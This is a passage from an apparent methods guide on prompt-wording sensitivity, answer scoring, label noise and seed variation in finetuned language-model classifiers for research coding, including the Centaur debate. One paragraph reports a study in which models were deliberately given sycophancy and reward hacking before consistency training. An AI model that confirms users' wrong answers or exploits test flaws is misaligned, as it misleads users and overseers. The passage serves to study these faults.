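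One wording accounts for much of the higher spread at 8B after training on the detailed instruction. On the bare question "Does the passage answer the query?", the model trained on that instruction scored 0.690, down from 0.702 before finetuning. Over the other nine wordings, its standard deviation is about 0.013 both before and after training. The model trained on the short instruction has a standard deviation of about 0.007 on the same nine, so the choice of training instruction still matters.

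The other two model families support only a cautious conclusion. Gemma-2-9B showed a smaller contrast in the same direction in all three seeds, but the interval for that contrast includes zero. Mistral-7B showed no such contrast. Choi also notes that the training instructions differ in length and explicitness, so the experiment can't show which property matters. Three seeds are too few to show much about variation between training runs.

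These figures should not be applied directly to yes-or-no labels, because nDCG depends only on the order of the passages. If a new wording makes every passage seem somewhat more relevant, the nDCG score stays the same, but every passage just below the boundary changes from no to yes. A team that uses labels has to measure how much recall and specificity vary across wordings on those labels.

Another experiment also shows that finetuning on one instruction can reduce the spread without removing it. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, tested LLaMA3-8B on 50 unseen prompts for each of five reasoning and reading datasets. The average standard deviation of accuracy was 8.4 points before finetuning and between 3.5 and 4.8 points after LoRA finetuning on a single prompt, depending on which of four methods was used to choose the prompt. Wei and colleagues present this as evidence that such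 finetuning is fragile. Accuracy does still vary by several points, but about half as much as before finetuning.

Rewording the training instruction can also change how a model performs on other tasks, even when its score on the trained task stays nearly the same. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training Prompt Matters*, finetuned models including Llama-2-7b-chat and Qwen3-8B on the same task with an original prompt and 20 paraphrases. The versions scored nearly equally when each was tested with its own training prompt, but their scores on other tasks diverged widely. Performance on those other tasks tended to fall less when the starting model already had a low loss on the training prompt. This hardly matters for a model used for only one task, but a team that wants one model to screen papers and also extract data should test both tasks after any change to the training instruction.

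### How scoring affects the measured spread

There are two common ways to get a label from a model that generates text. In free generation, the model writes its answer and a program reads the label from it. In forced choice, the program calculates the probability of each permitted label and picks the most probable one.

Choi compared free generation with forced choice on product search, using Qwen3-8B to decide whether a product matches a query. Under free generation, instruction sensitivity rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 after training on one instruction and to 0.0171 after training on another. Under forced choice, it fell from 0.0136 to 0.0119 after training on the first instruction and rose only to 0.0138 after training on the second. Unreadable answers can't explain this difference, because 99.8% of the freely generated outputs were valid labels.

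The differences are very small, and Choi gives no intervals for this task. The accuracies before finetuning are all whole multiples of 1/600, so the test set probably has 600 items. Before finetuning, the two scoring methods differ by at most three correct answers under any instruction, but their sensitivities are 0.0121 and 0.0136. A few items can therefore produce a gap of 0.0015, and the reversal consists of changes only slightly larger than that, a rise of 0.0020 and a fall of 0.0017. The larger rise, to 0.0171, is harder to attribute to a few items.

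Another difference from the passage-ranking test is that the ten wordings included the training instructions. With free generation, training on the first instruction raised accuracy by 5.5 points under that wording, compared with an average of 1.1 points under the other nine. This is direct evidence that finetuning partly ties a model to its training instruction. Excluding the training wording also changes how to interpret the result, because the standard deviation over the nine unseen wordings fell from about 0.012 to 0.008. For the model trained on the other instruction, the standard deviation over the nine unseen wordings still rose, from about 0.012 to 0.015.

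Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from crude scoring and not from the models. A rigid matching program marks "the second option" wrong when it expects "B". Comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" can be equally misleading if the model was about to begin its answer with "The". If a new prompt changes how the model phrases its answer, these scoring methods will make the model's knowledge appear to have changed.

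They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and replaced the crude scoring with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Consistent with the argument, the judge made little difference on mathematics problems, where the matching program already recognised equivalent expressions.

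NVIDIA's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* gives a similar explanation for swings of up to 15 points in early versions of its Nemotron models. The models could solve the problems, but small changes in wording led them to format their answers wrongly.

The argument is convincing for the benchmarks that Hua and colleagues tested, but it doesn't justify dismissing instruction sensitivity in general. In their own human check, people graded the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The answer was right every time or wrong every time for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For the rest, the choice of template affected whether the answer was correct. Average accuracy can hide these changes, as it can with FLUKE's altered texts, but they matter to a researcher who uses each answer as data.

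Models used as judges also change their answers when the wording changes. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 general models 880 items to judge and accepted only a small, fixed set of labels. Each model saw each item four times, twice under each of two equivalent instructions. To separate the effect of wording from random variation, they subtracted each model's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by more than the threshold they had set for practical importance.

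The largest loss came from rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and it remained the largest with the scale collapsed to two values. Wording may therefore affect judgments of vague concepts more than factual ones, whatever the number of labels. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a far smaller test, also found that rewording an instruction can change the verdict. Two equivalent instructions led GPT-4o-mini to the same majority verdict on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven.

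Studies also disagree about which scoring method is less stable. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, varied prompt formatting for eight open models and found free generation less stable than forced choice on every one. For Gemma 2 9B, the average standard deviation was 0.16 with free generation and 0.015 with forced choice. Hua and colleagues had found a standard deviation of 0.28 for a model of the same name and size when they compared label probabilities.

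The likely reason is that Seleznyov and colleagues put two worked examples in every prompt, which makes the label probabilities meaningful by showing the model what an answer looks like. They also graded generated answers by exact match, which may have inflated the instability of free generation. A finetuned classifier is trained on thousands of examples of its label format, so it is closer to their setup.

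A misread answer puts a wrong label in the dataset, so it counts as an error for research use even if it doesn't reflect the model's ability. The data-sharing team should test with the same scoring method it will use on the 40,000 articles and count invalid outputs separately for each wording. If it saves the raw outputs and the label probabilities, it can also score the same run both by reading the generated answers and by forced choice. If the spread between wordings disappears under forced choice, the team should improve the program that reads the answers or switch to forced choice. If the spread remains, the wording is changing the model's decision.

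### Training on varied instructions

The obvious remedy is to vary the wording during finetuning. Wei and colleagues had ten commercial models write prompts for each task, then used 400 of the prompts for training and kept 50 others for testing. They switched to a new random prompt every few training steps. With one training setting for all five datasets, LLaMA3-8B reached an average accuracy of 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The best version trained on a single prompt averaged 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. The headline results are slightly better because they come from choosing a training setting separately for each dataset. About ten good prompts usually gave most of the benefit, and a small team can write that many in an afternoon.

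Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) found less encouraging results in a more recent comparison, *Prompt-Robust Language Models*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets with kinds of task absent from the training data. Varied wordings helped the small models most. For Llama3.2-1B, the score on the worst wording rose from 0.210 to 0.363 on Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. But the gap between the best and worst wording remained at 40–57% of performance under every method. On Llama3.1-8B, several of the methods lowered the worst-case score.

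That gap is probably larger than a single-task research model would show, because the task was unfamiliar to these models as well as the wording. Rouge-L also penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise.

The most useful practical result from Sadrieh and Štefánik is that the best simple method put only one wording in each training batch. They calculated that different wordings of the same example would change 57–64% of the weights in conflicting directions. A batch that contains all the wordings averages these changes, so some of the learning cancels out. Two more elaborate methods, which penalize inconsistent probabilities or inconsistent internal states, mostly did no better than varying the wording. The penalties worked on data like the training data but not on new tasks.

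NVIDIA keeps the standard instruction for 25% of the training examples and uses varied ones for the other 75%. It chose this ratio from internal tests and gives no controlled comparison. The data-sharing team could reasonably do something similar with ten to twenty training wordings, but it would need to keep the ten test wordings out of training so that the test still measures how the model handles unfamiliar instructions.

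### Correcting or averaging the answers

Other remedies don't change the training. Seleznyov and colleagues compared five methods on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They varied capitalization, separators and the style of the answer options but not the wording, so the results apply to paraphrases only by analogy. The baseline was the same model with two worked examples in the prompt. They counted a method as better than the baseline on a model if it significantly reduced the performance gap between the best and worst of ten formats.

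| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each label's average log-probability over a batch | Smaller gap on 6 of 8 models |
| Template ensemble | Averages the label probabilities over several formats | Smaller gap on 4 of 8, but lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalises answers that change when random words in the input change | Ranked last on balanced data |
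| LoRA on varied formats | Finetunes on the same examples in many formats | Much higher accuracy, smaller gap on 1 of 8 |
| LoRA with a consistency penalty | Adds a penalty when formats give different probabilities | Larger spread and lower accuracy than plain LoRA |

The rank in the third row is for a measure of classification quality, not for the gap. Seleznyov and colleagues compared LoRA on varied formats against worked examples, which already make a model more consistent, and not against LoRA on a single format. Their experiment therefore can't show what the variety added, so the weak result for LoRA contradicts Wei and colleagues less than it seems to.

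Batch calibration needs no training and almost no extra computing, but it assumes that the labels are roughly balanced. Suppose data sharing is rare and the average log-probabilities in a batch correspond to 10% for yes and 90% for no. If the model gives an article a 20% probability of yes, that article is above average for yes and below average for no, so calibration labels it yes. When Seleznyov and colleagues rebuilt their tasks so that one label made up 90% of the items, the performance of batch calibration fell more than that of any other method. Screening for a systematic review is usually at least that unbalanced, so researchers should avoid this correction there unless they can supply the true proportions.

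Averaging over instructions is safer, provided that one bad instruction can't dominate. In the template ensemble, a single poor format sometimes pulled down the average probability for everything. Majority voting avoids this because each format gets one vote, however extreme its probabilities. Seleznyov and colleagues tested it on ten tasks each with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two large general models from 2025. The average gap between the best and worst formats fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. Without voting, the gap reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

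With five instructions, the data-sharing team would need 200,000 outputs instead of 40,000, which is feasible with a small model on the team's own machine. The team can also use the votes to find doubtful articles worth reading, such as those with a 3–2 split. A 5–0 vote can still be wrong, because the same model answers all five instructions and will repeat any error that doesn't depend on the wording.

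### When consistency entrenches a fault

Some methods train a model to give consistent answers across rewordings of an instruction, using its own outputs as targets. This avoids the cost of human labeling, but it can lower instruction sensitivity without making the model's answers more accurate. If the data-sharing model counts "available on request" as shared data under eight of ten wordings, training it for consistency may well produce the same mistake under all ten.

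Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this risk on open models with 7 to 70 billion weights that they had deliberately given a fault. One fault was sycophancy, here meaning that the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One kind, which trains the model to have the same internal activations whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue, raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points. But it reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the test instead of doing the task, by 55.2 points.

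Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable the fault already is. A sycophantic model confirms the wrong answer in much the same way each time, so the targets it produces for itself contain the fault. Reward hacking takes many forms, so it tends to disappear.

The effect is not universal. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base Llama 3.1 models but hardly changed on average in the versions their developer had already trained to follow instructions. The fault most like a coding error was a false association in restaurant reviews between mentioning the ambiance and a particular rating. The five methods that generate new training labels had no systematic effect on this association. Of the two that directly penalise inconsistency, one strengthened it and the other weakened it.

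A consistency penalty carries less of this risk when the model is also trained on human labels, because that training still moves the model away from its mistakes, except where the labels contain the same mistakes. After any training of this kind, the team should check recall and specificity against fresh human coding in each group of journals, because a lower S alone does not show that the model has improved.

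## Checking that the answer changes when the question does

A model that completely ignores its instruction has an instruction sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. Finetuning on one instruction can produce such a model, because the instruction is the same in every example and only the articles help to lower the loss. Suppose the data-sharing model has learned to output yes whenever an article contains the heading "Data availability". It will give the same labels under ten paraphrases of its question and under "Does this article report a randomised trial?" A team that tests paraphrases should therefore also test changes to the question that ought to change the answer.

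### Three changes and the results to expect

| Test | New instruction | Model that reads the question | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | None, only the article | Has to guess, unless something else reveals the task | Same labels |
| Contradiction | "Answer no if this article shares its data and yes if it does not." | Reverses every label | Same labels |
| Small change of meaning | "Does this article share its data without a request to the authors?" | Changes only the articles that share on request | Same labels |

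Removing the instruction is the easiest test to run, but it reveals little about a model finetuned on a single question. The model has already learned the task in training, so it may still label correctly without the instruction. The test is more useful for a model that has learned many tasks and needs something in the prompt to specify which one to do.

Contradiction has a clearer expected result, but a model can fail it for two reasons. It may have missed the new instruction, or it may have registered it and still followed the pattern of its thousands of training examples. Otmakhova and colleagues found that negation by itself also causes trouble, even in general models.

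Slightly changing the question's meaning avoids both problems because the new question is one a colleague might ask. This takes more preparation because the team has to know which answers should change.

### The data-sharing case worked through

If the coding rules count "available on request" as sharing, the new question is narrower than the old one, so the correct answer can only change from yes to no.

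| What the article offers | Shares its data? | Shares without a request to the authors? |
|---|---|---|
| Files in a public repository | Yes | Yes |
| Files in the journal's supplement | Yes | Yes |
| Files from an archive whose own committee approves access | Yes | Yes |
| Data "available from the authors on reasonable request" | Yes | **No** |
| Some files in a repository, the rest on request | Yes | The rules must decide |
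| No data, or no statement about data | No | No |

Coders can prepare for this test with little extra work by noting how each article shares its data when they first label it. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 coded articles share data, 90 of them only on request, and that the coding rules settle the mixed cases. The model should change 90 labels and keep the other 910.

The team should report those two groups separately. A model that labels every article correctly under the old question and gives the same labels under the new one changes none of the 90, but its accuracy on the new question is 91%. If the model changes 72 of the 90, its rate of correct changes is 80%, with a 95% interval of about eight points either way. The team can use paraphrases to set a baseline for that rate. If harmless rewording already changes 4% of the labels on these articles, four changes out of 90 are no evidence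 that the model responded to the new condition. Any change from no to yes is an error or an inconsistency, and the team can count those changes on all 40,000 articles without human labels.

Researchers should run the same test on the starting model. If it changes 70 of the 90 labels and the finetuned model changes five, finetuning has taught the model to disregard the question. A team that will only ever ask its original question can still use the finetuned model as a classifier if its recall and specificity are good enough. But the team can't change a definition by editing the instruction, and it shouldn't cite the model's stability under paraphrases as evidence that the model understood the coding rules.

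Finetuning on both questions with the same articles might fix this. Each of the 90 articles would then appear twice, once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and only the instruction would differ. The model could still memorise these two questions without learning to read others, so the team should test it on a third, such as whether the article shares its data without a fee.

### Centaur without its instructions

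Researchers have argued over this problem in Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Binz and colleagues finetuned on 160 psychology experiments. Each prompt contains the task instructions and a transcript of one participant's session, showing what the person saw, what they chose and what happened. Centaur gives a probability for each choice. Its score is its average loss on the choices people made, so lower is better, and assigning equal probability to two options scores 0.69. On participants left out of training, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models, the small mathematical models that psychologists build for particular tasks.

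Xie and Zhu (2025) suspected in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur owed much of this advantage to patterns in people's sequences of choices, such as repeating the last one. Centaur could beat cognitive models even when the prompt described no task. On other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models when Xie and Zhu kept the task but removed the participant's earlier choices.

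Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts in three ways for the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people best. They removed the instruction, replaced it with an order to answer J every time, or removed everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instruction was removed or replaced, and on two of the four when only the choices were left. It did significantly better with the intact prompt than with any of the altered ones. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

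The cognitive models turn out to be easy to beat on these tasks. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, reran Centaur with parts of the prompt removed and listed the score for guessing evenly among the options beside the results. The condition in the last column of the table is close to Liu and Ding's third condition, but its prompt keeps a short statement of the permitted answers.

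| Task | Even guessing | Cognitive model | Centaur, full prompt | Centaur, no instruction | Centaur, earlier choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden task | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Multiple-cue judgment | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 |
| Multi-task reinforcement learning | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Spatially correlated bandit | 3.40 | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 |

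In the garden task, people learn which trees to plant in which garden. The cognitive model does worse there than even guessing, so Centaur beats it with only the earlier choices to go on, although Centaur itself is then guessing. (Binz and colleagues had reported 0.38 for Centaur on this task, where the rerun with newer software gave 0.49.)

Oh and Gobet's own measure compares each result with guessing:

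R = (ln k − L_changed) / (ln k − L_full)

Here k is the number of options, ln k is the score for guessing evenly among them, and L is the model's score with either the changed or the full prompt. R is 1 if the change leaves the score unchanged and 0 if the model does no better than guessing with the changed prompt. For multi-task reinforcement learning without the instruction, R is (1.10 − 0.66) / (1.10 − 0.57), or 0.83. Across the four tasks, Centaur keeps between 83% and 100% of its advantage over guessing when the instruction is missing, but between 0% and 53% when the prompt contains only the earlier choices.

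Oh and Gobet also finetuned eight smaller Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on the same data and tested them on 27 experiments. Without the instruction, the models kept 84% of their advantage on average. When Oh and Gobet kept each transcript's layout but replaced its contents with vague phrases such as "some points", R fell to −0.12. When the transcripts contained only the earlier choices, R was −0.26. The first result agrees with Liu and Ding's, since the instruction matters little. The other two results count against the idea that these models merely continue a pattern of choices, because they show that the models use what the participants saw and the outcomes they received.

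But a removal test can exaggerate how much a model depended on what was removed. A model that had only lost information could still guess evenly and score zero. The negative scores mean that the altered prompts misled the models, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar text rather than missing content. In two experiments, the models even did better with vague transcripts and a one-line instruction than with full transcripts and no instruction.

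Liu and Ding's misleading instruction is also harder to interpret than it looks, because Centaur was trained to predict people's behavior rather than to follow instructions. If the transcript shows a participant pressing both I and J, that person evidently wasn't following a rule to always press J, and a good predictor should disregard the rule. A fairer test would give the misleading instruction with no earlier choices, or with choices from people who had actually received it.

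### What the defence of Centaur can claim

Four tasks out of 160 experiments are a small sample, and Liu and Ding say their results don't invalidate the general approach. In the original study, Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. Centaur had trained on a task about spaceships, and it scored 0.51 on a version of the same task about magic carpets, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a cognitive model (lower is better). On a gambling task with three options, where the closest training experiments had two, it scored 0.42, against 0.62 for Llama and 0.98 for the cognitive model. It also beat Llama on logical reasoning, a domain kept out of the training data. In three other experiments, they fed Centaur its own choices instead of a participant's, and it still behaved much as people do, which is hard to explain if it only continues human sequences.

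*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) provides further support from a field far from the training data. It compared Centaur with Llama on nine studies in which people answered questions about computer code. Centaur predicted the answers better in seven. Its overall advantage, in standard deviations, was 0.17 with full prompts and 0.43 without the earlier tasks and answers, so it depended on that history less than Llama did. Removing the code or the task description reduced the advantage to 0.13. But the advantage grew sharply when the prompt contained no information. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that training had made Centaur favour single-character answers, which improves its score without any insight into programmers.

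The Centaur researchers had not responded to questions about the retest when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. In that article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, says Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof but have not refuted the wider programme. That seems fair for claims about understanding. Oh and Gobet's results are fairly reassuring about Centaur's ability to predict choices in the kinds of experiment it was trained on.

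A researcher who wants to know how people would react to a new instruction needs a different kind of evidence, and the results for this are worse. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios and changed a few letters or words in each to greatly alter its meaning. People and models rated both versions, with negative numbers for immoral acts. The table gives average ratings from people and from GPT-4o-mini, a small general model.

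| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame him" → to "shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly "neighbor" → "mosquito" | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying "things for themselves" → "food for their children" | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Copying a classmate's exam "answer sheet" → "notes" | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

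The first three changes hardly affected the model's answers, but the fourth affected them more than it affected people's. Schröder and colleagues report notable discrepancies for Centaur too, so finetuning on millions of human choices did not remove the problem. Some of the new sentences are very odd, and people disagreed about them much more than about most of the originals, so the averages near zero partly reflect confusion. Still, having people rate both versions makes the test informative because it shows how far the model's answer should have moved.

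### When people also react to the wording

Comparing models that predict survey answers with human respondents is essential, because people respond to wording too. More people will say that a government should "not allow" something than that it should "forbid" it, although the two amount to the same policy. A model that predicts identical answers to both questions has an instruction sensitivity of zero but misses this difference in how the public answers.

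The prompt of such a model contains two kinds of wording that need opposite tests. Respondents never see the text that describes them or sets the model's answer format, so rewording it should not change the prediction. Suh and colleagues found large differences between three ways of describing the same group to Llama-3-70B, and these differences were therefore entirely model error. Respondents do see the survey question, so when it changes, the prediction should change as much as their answers do.

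The standard way to measure the human effect is a split-ballot experiment, in which a survey gives each version of a question to a random half of its respondents. If H is the share of people who agree, M is the share that the model predicts, and A and B are the two wordings, the model's error in the wording effect is

E = (M_B − M_A) − (H_B − H_A)

Suppose 40% of people agree under wording A and 55% under wording B, while the model predicts 42% and 44%. The model is off by only two points under A, but it predicts a wording effect of two points when the real effect is 15, so E is −13. With 1,000 respondents for each wording, the 95% interval for the human effect is about four points either way, so sampling error is too small to explain the difference. If the wording had not changed people's answers, the model's two-point effect would have been an error, but a survey of this size could not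 have established that.

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* applies the same idea to a change of country.

This 2026 study changed only the country in descriptions of European Social Survey respondents, then compared the change in the model's average answers with the real difference between the countries. The correlation across 216 such effects was 0.66. Among effects larger than 0.02, the direction was right 72% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. A perfect match was unlikely because the real populations differ in more than their country.

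There is little direct evidence on how rewording affects models finetuned for surveys. Suh and colleagues' model did about as well on a second organisation's questions as on its own, but those questions differ in subject as well as wording, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of wording. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) comes a little closer to isolating it. Llama3-8B-Instruct and a distilled Qwen 7B model were finetuned on the official Chinese translation of the survey, and both did slightly but not significantly worse than in English. But the training language changed along with the test language, so this doesn't show what happens when a user rewords a question after training.

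General models without finetuning give different answers when the language of a questionnaire changes. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), repeating the run with the same 30 simulated respondents moved average answers by 0.05 points on the answer scale, and switching between Lithuanian and English moved them about five times as far. Bilingual people would need to answer both versions to show how much of the shift between languages is error.

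The evidence for Centaur has a similar gap. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people in Centaur's training data did the original experiments, often with pictures and time limits, while Centaur received written transcripts. Nobody had given the written versions to people. So if Centaur's answers change when a transcript changes, researchers need new human data to find out whether people reading the same text would react the same way.

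## Retraining with worse labels and different seeds

A team can test another instruction quickly because the finished model stays the same. Wrong training labels and the seed affect the weights themselves, so the team can measure their effects only by training the model again, which is practical with a small model. Retraining shows how much the mistakes in the training labels worsen the model's performance, and how many of the 40,000 data-sharing labels would have been different with another seed.

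### Measuring the error already in the labels

Suppose the data-sharing team trained its model on 3,000 labelled articles. It draws 300 of them at random and has an experienced coder relabel them without seeing the first labels. Where the two labels differ, a third person has to read the article and decide, because the disagreement doesn't show which coder was wrong. If each coder independently mislabels 5% of articles, they will disagree on 9.5%, almost twice the error rate of either.

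If 15 of the 300 original labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%. The team notes the direction of each mistake, the group of journals and the likely reason. Fifteen mistakes are too few for precise percentages, but the team would notice if 12 of them involved articles that offer data on request.

The team then makes copies of the training file in which it deliberately changes 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels. Flipping a label that was already wrong corrects it. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the team flips a random share f, the total error is therefore

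e + f(1 − 2e)

If 5% of the labels are already wrong, flipping 10% of all labels raises the total error to 14%. The team should make one set of copies with random errors and another with errors that follow the pattern it found when recoding. Training on each version, including the original file, with five seeds takes 35 runs.

The team scores every run on its development set and plots recall and specificity for each group of journals against the total label error, with one dot per run. If recall barely falls as the label error rises from 5% to 10%, correcting the existing mistakes will probably gain little. If recall falls steeply, better labels are worth paying for. This reasoning holds only if the added errors resemble the real ones.

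### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Suppose a fraction p of the articles with a certain wording share their data, and coders flip a random fraction f of the labels. The fraction of these articles labelled yes is then f + (1 − 2f)p. As long as f is below 50%, this is above one half exactly when p is, so the most common label is still the correct one. If all the articles with that wording share their data and 40% of the labels are flipped, 60% are still labelled yes. The model needs more examples to detect such a small majority and will be less confident, but it can still learn the right rule.

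If the coders label most "available on request" articles no when the coding rules require yes, the model learns the mistake, as in the earlier example of sarcastic posts. More labels from the same coders only make the model more confident in it. Random mistakes also do damage if they all go in one direction. If coders overlook 30% of data statements and never invent one, the share labelled yes is 0.7p, where p is the true share, and this exceeds one half only when p is above 0.71. The model will miss borderline true cases, and its recall will fall.

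Khan and Misri (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They finetuned Laya, a ModernBERT-large classifier with about 395 million weights that chooses among named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model had written and labelled all 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test items. For the patterned errors, they replaced the correct option with whichever wrong option Laya already scored highest.

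| Training labels changed | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of four seeds) | 86.9% | – |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20%, to the most plausible wrong option | 79.4% | −7.4 |

At the same error rate, patterned errors lowered accuracy more than twice as much as random ones. Laya was about as accurate when trained on 564 clean examples (79.8%) as when trained on all 2,818 with plausible wrong labels on a fifth of them. Random errors also lowered its confidence. Its average stated probability was 6.6 points above its accuracy after clean training and 24.3 points below it after training with 40% errors, partly because the training program also used wrong labels to adjust the probabilities.

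Each result with changed labels comes from a single run. Khan and Misri also identified the plausible wrong options on the test items themselves, which may exaggerate the gap. Human labelling mistakes may be worse than either kind. Khan and Misri cite NoiseBench, a benchmark for finding names in text, on which real labelling errors did considerably more harm than simulated ones.

### Three generative models trained on wrong labels

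In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026), Li and Sen tested GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks. They introduced errors into 20%, 30% or 40% of the training data. For review sentiment, they swapped positive and negative labels. For question answering, they replaced the answer with one from another question, and for English–French translation, they replaced the translation with an unrelated French sentence. In separate runs, they left the answers correct but added typing errors to about 10% of the words in the input texts, or grammatical errors to about 15%.

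The table gives accuracy for sentiment, F1 (here a measure of word overlap) for question answering, and BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for translation.

| Task and model | Clean | 20% wrong answers | 30% | 40% | 40% typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
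| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong labels in the training data did far more harm than typing errors. On sentiment, wrong labels lowered Qwen2's score from 94.4% to 57.7%, not far above guessing between two labels, while typing errors lowered it by 0.2 points. Grammatical errors made equally little difference. All the test texts were clean, so these results don't show how the models would handle misspelled documents in practice.

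The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. GPT-2 scored 75.5% when Li and Sen flipped labels on examples selected for their influence on training, and 82.3% when they chose the examples at random. If the examples for the other rows were selected for influence too, those rows may also overstate the harm from random mistakes.

Some scores rose with more noise, which is hard to explain as an effect of the noise itself. Llama-2 scored higher on sentiment with 30% of labels wrong than with none, and higher on questions when 40% of answers were wrong than when 30% were. GPT-2's score on questions rose from 34.9 to 44.0 when the share of inputs with typing errors increased from 30% to 40%. Variation between seeds may explain these results. When Li and Sen retrained Llama-2 on sentiment with three more seeds and 40% of labels flipped, it scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. With clean labels, it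 scored between 94.0% and 94.5% on all three seeds.

From a single run at 40%, a team could therefore have concluded that wrong labels do no harm, moderate harm or severe harm. The clean runs did not show this spread, so a team needs several seeds at every level of error. The score of 27.2% is well below guessing, which could mean that the model learned to reverse the labels or that it often wrote something that was not a label. Counting unusable answers separately would distinguish the two.

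### Copies that differ only by seed

The seed determines the order of the training examples and the initial values of any new weights, such as those in an adapter. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, finetuned 100 copies of BERT with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On test data similar to the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Several rules fit the training data about equally well, and the seed influenced which one a copy learned.

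Recent experiments use far fewer seeds but show that larger models can vary too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, finetuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with LoRA to reason in Greek and tested it on mathematics, common sense and logic. Three copies trained with different seeds averaged 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. On logic, which made up only 8.7% of the reasoning examples in the training corpus, they scored 56.2%, 35.6% and 54.0%. The weakest copy failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting errors explain part of the gap.

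To detect a true difference Δ between two training recipes, when scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

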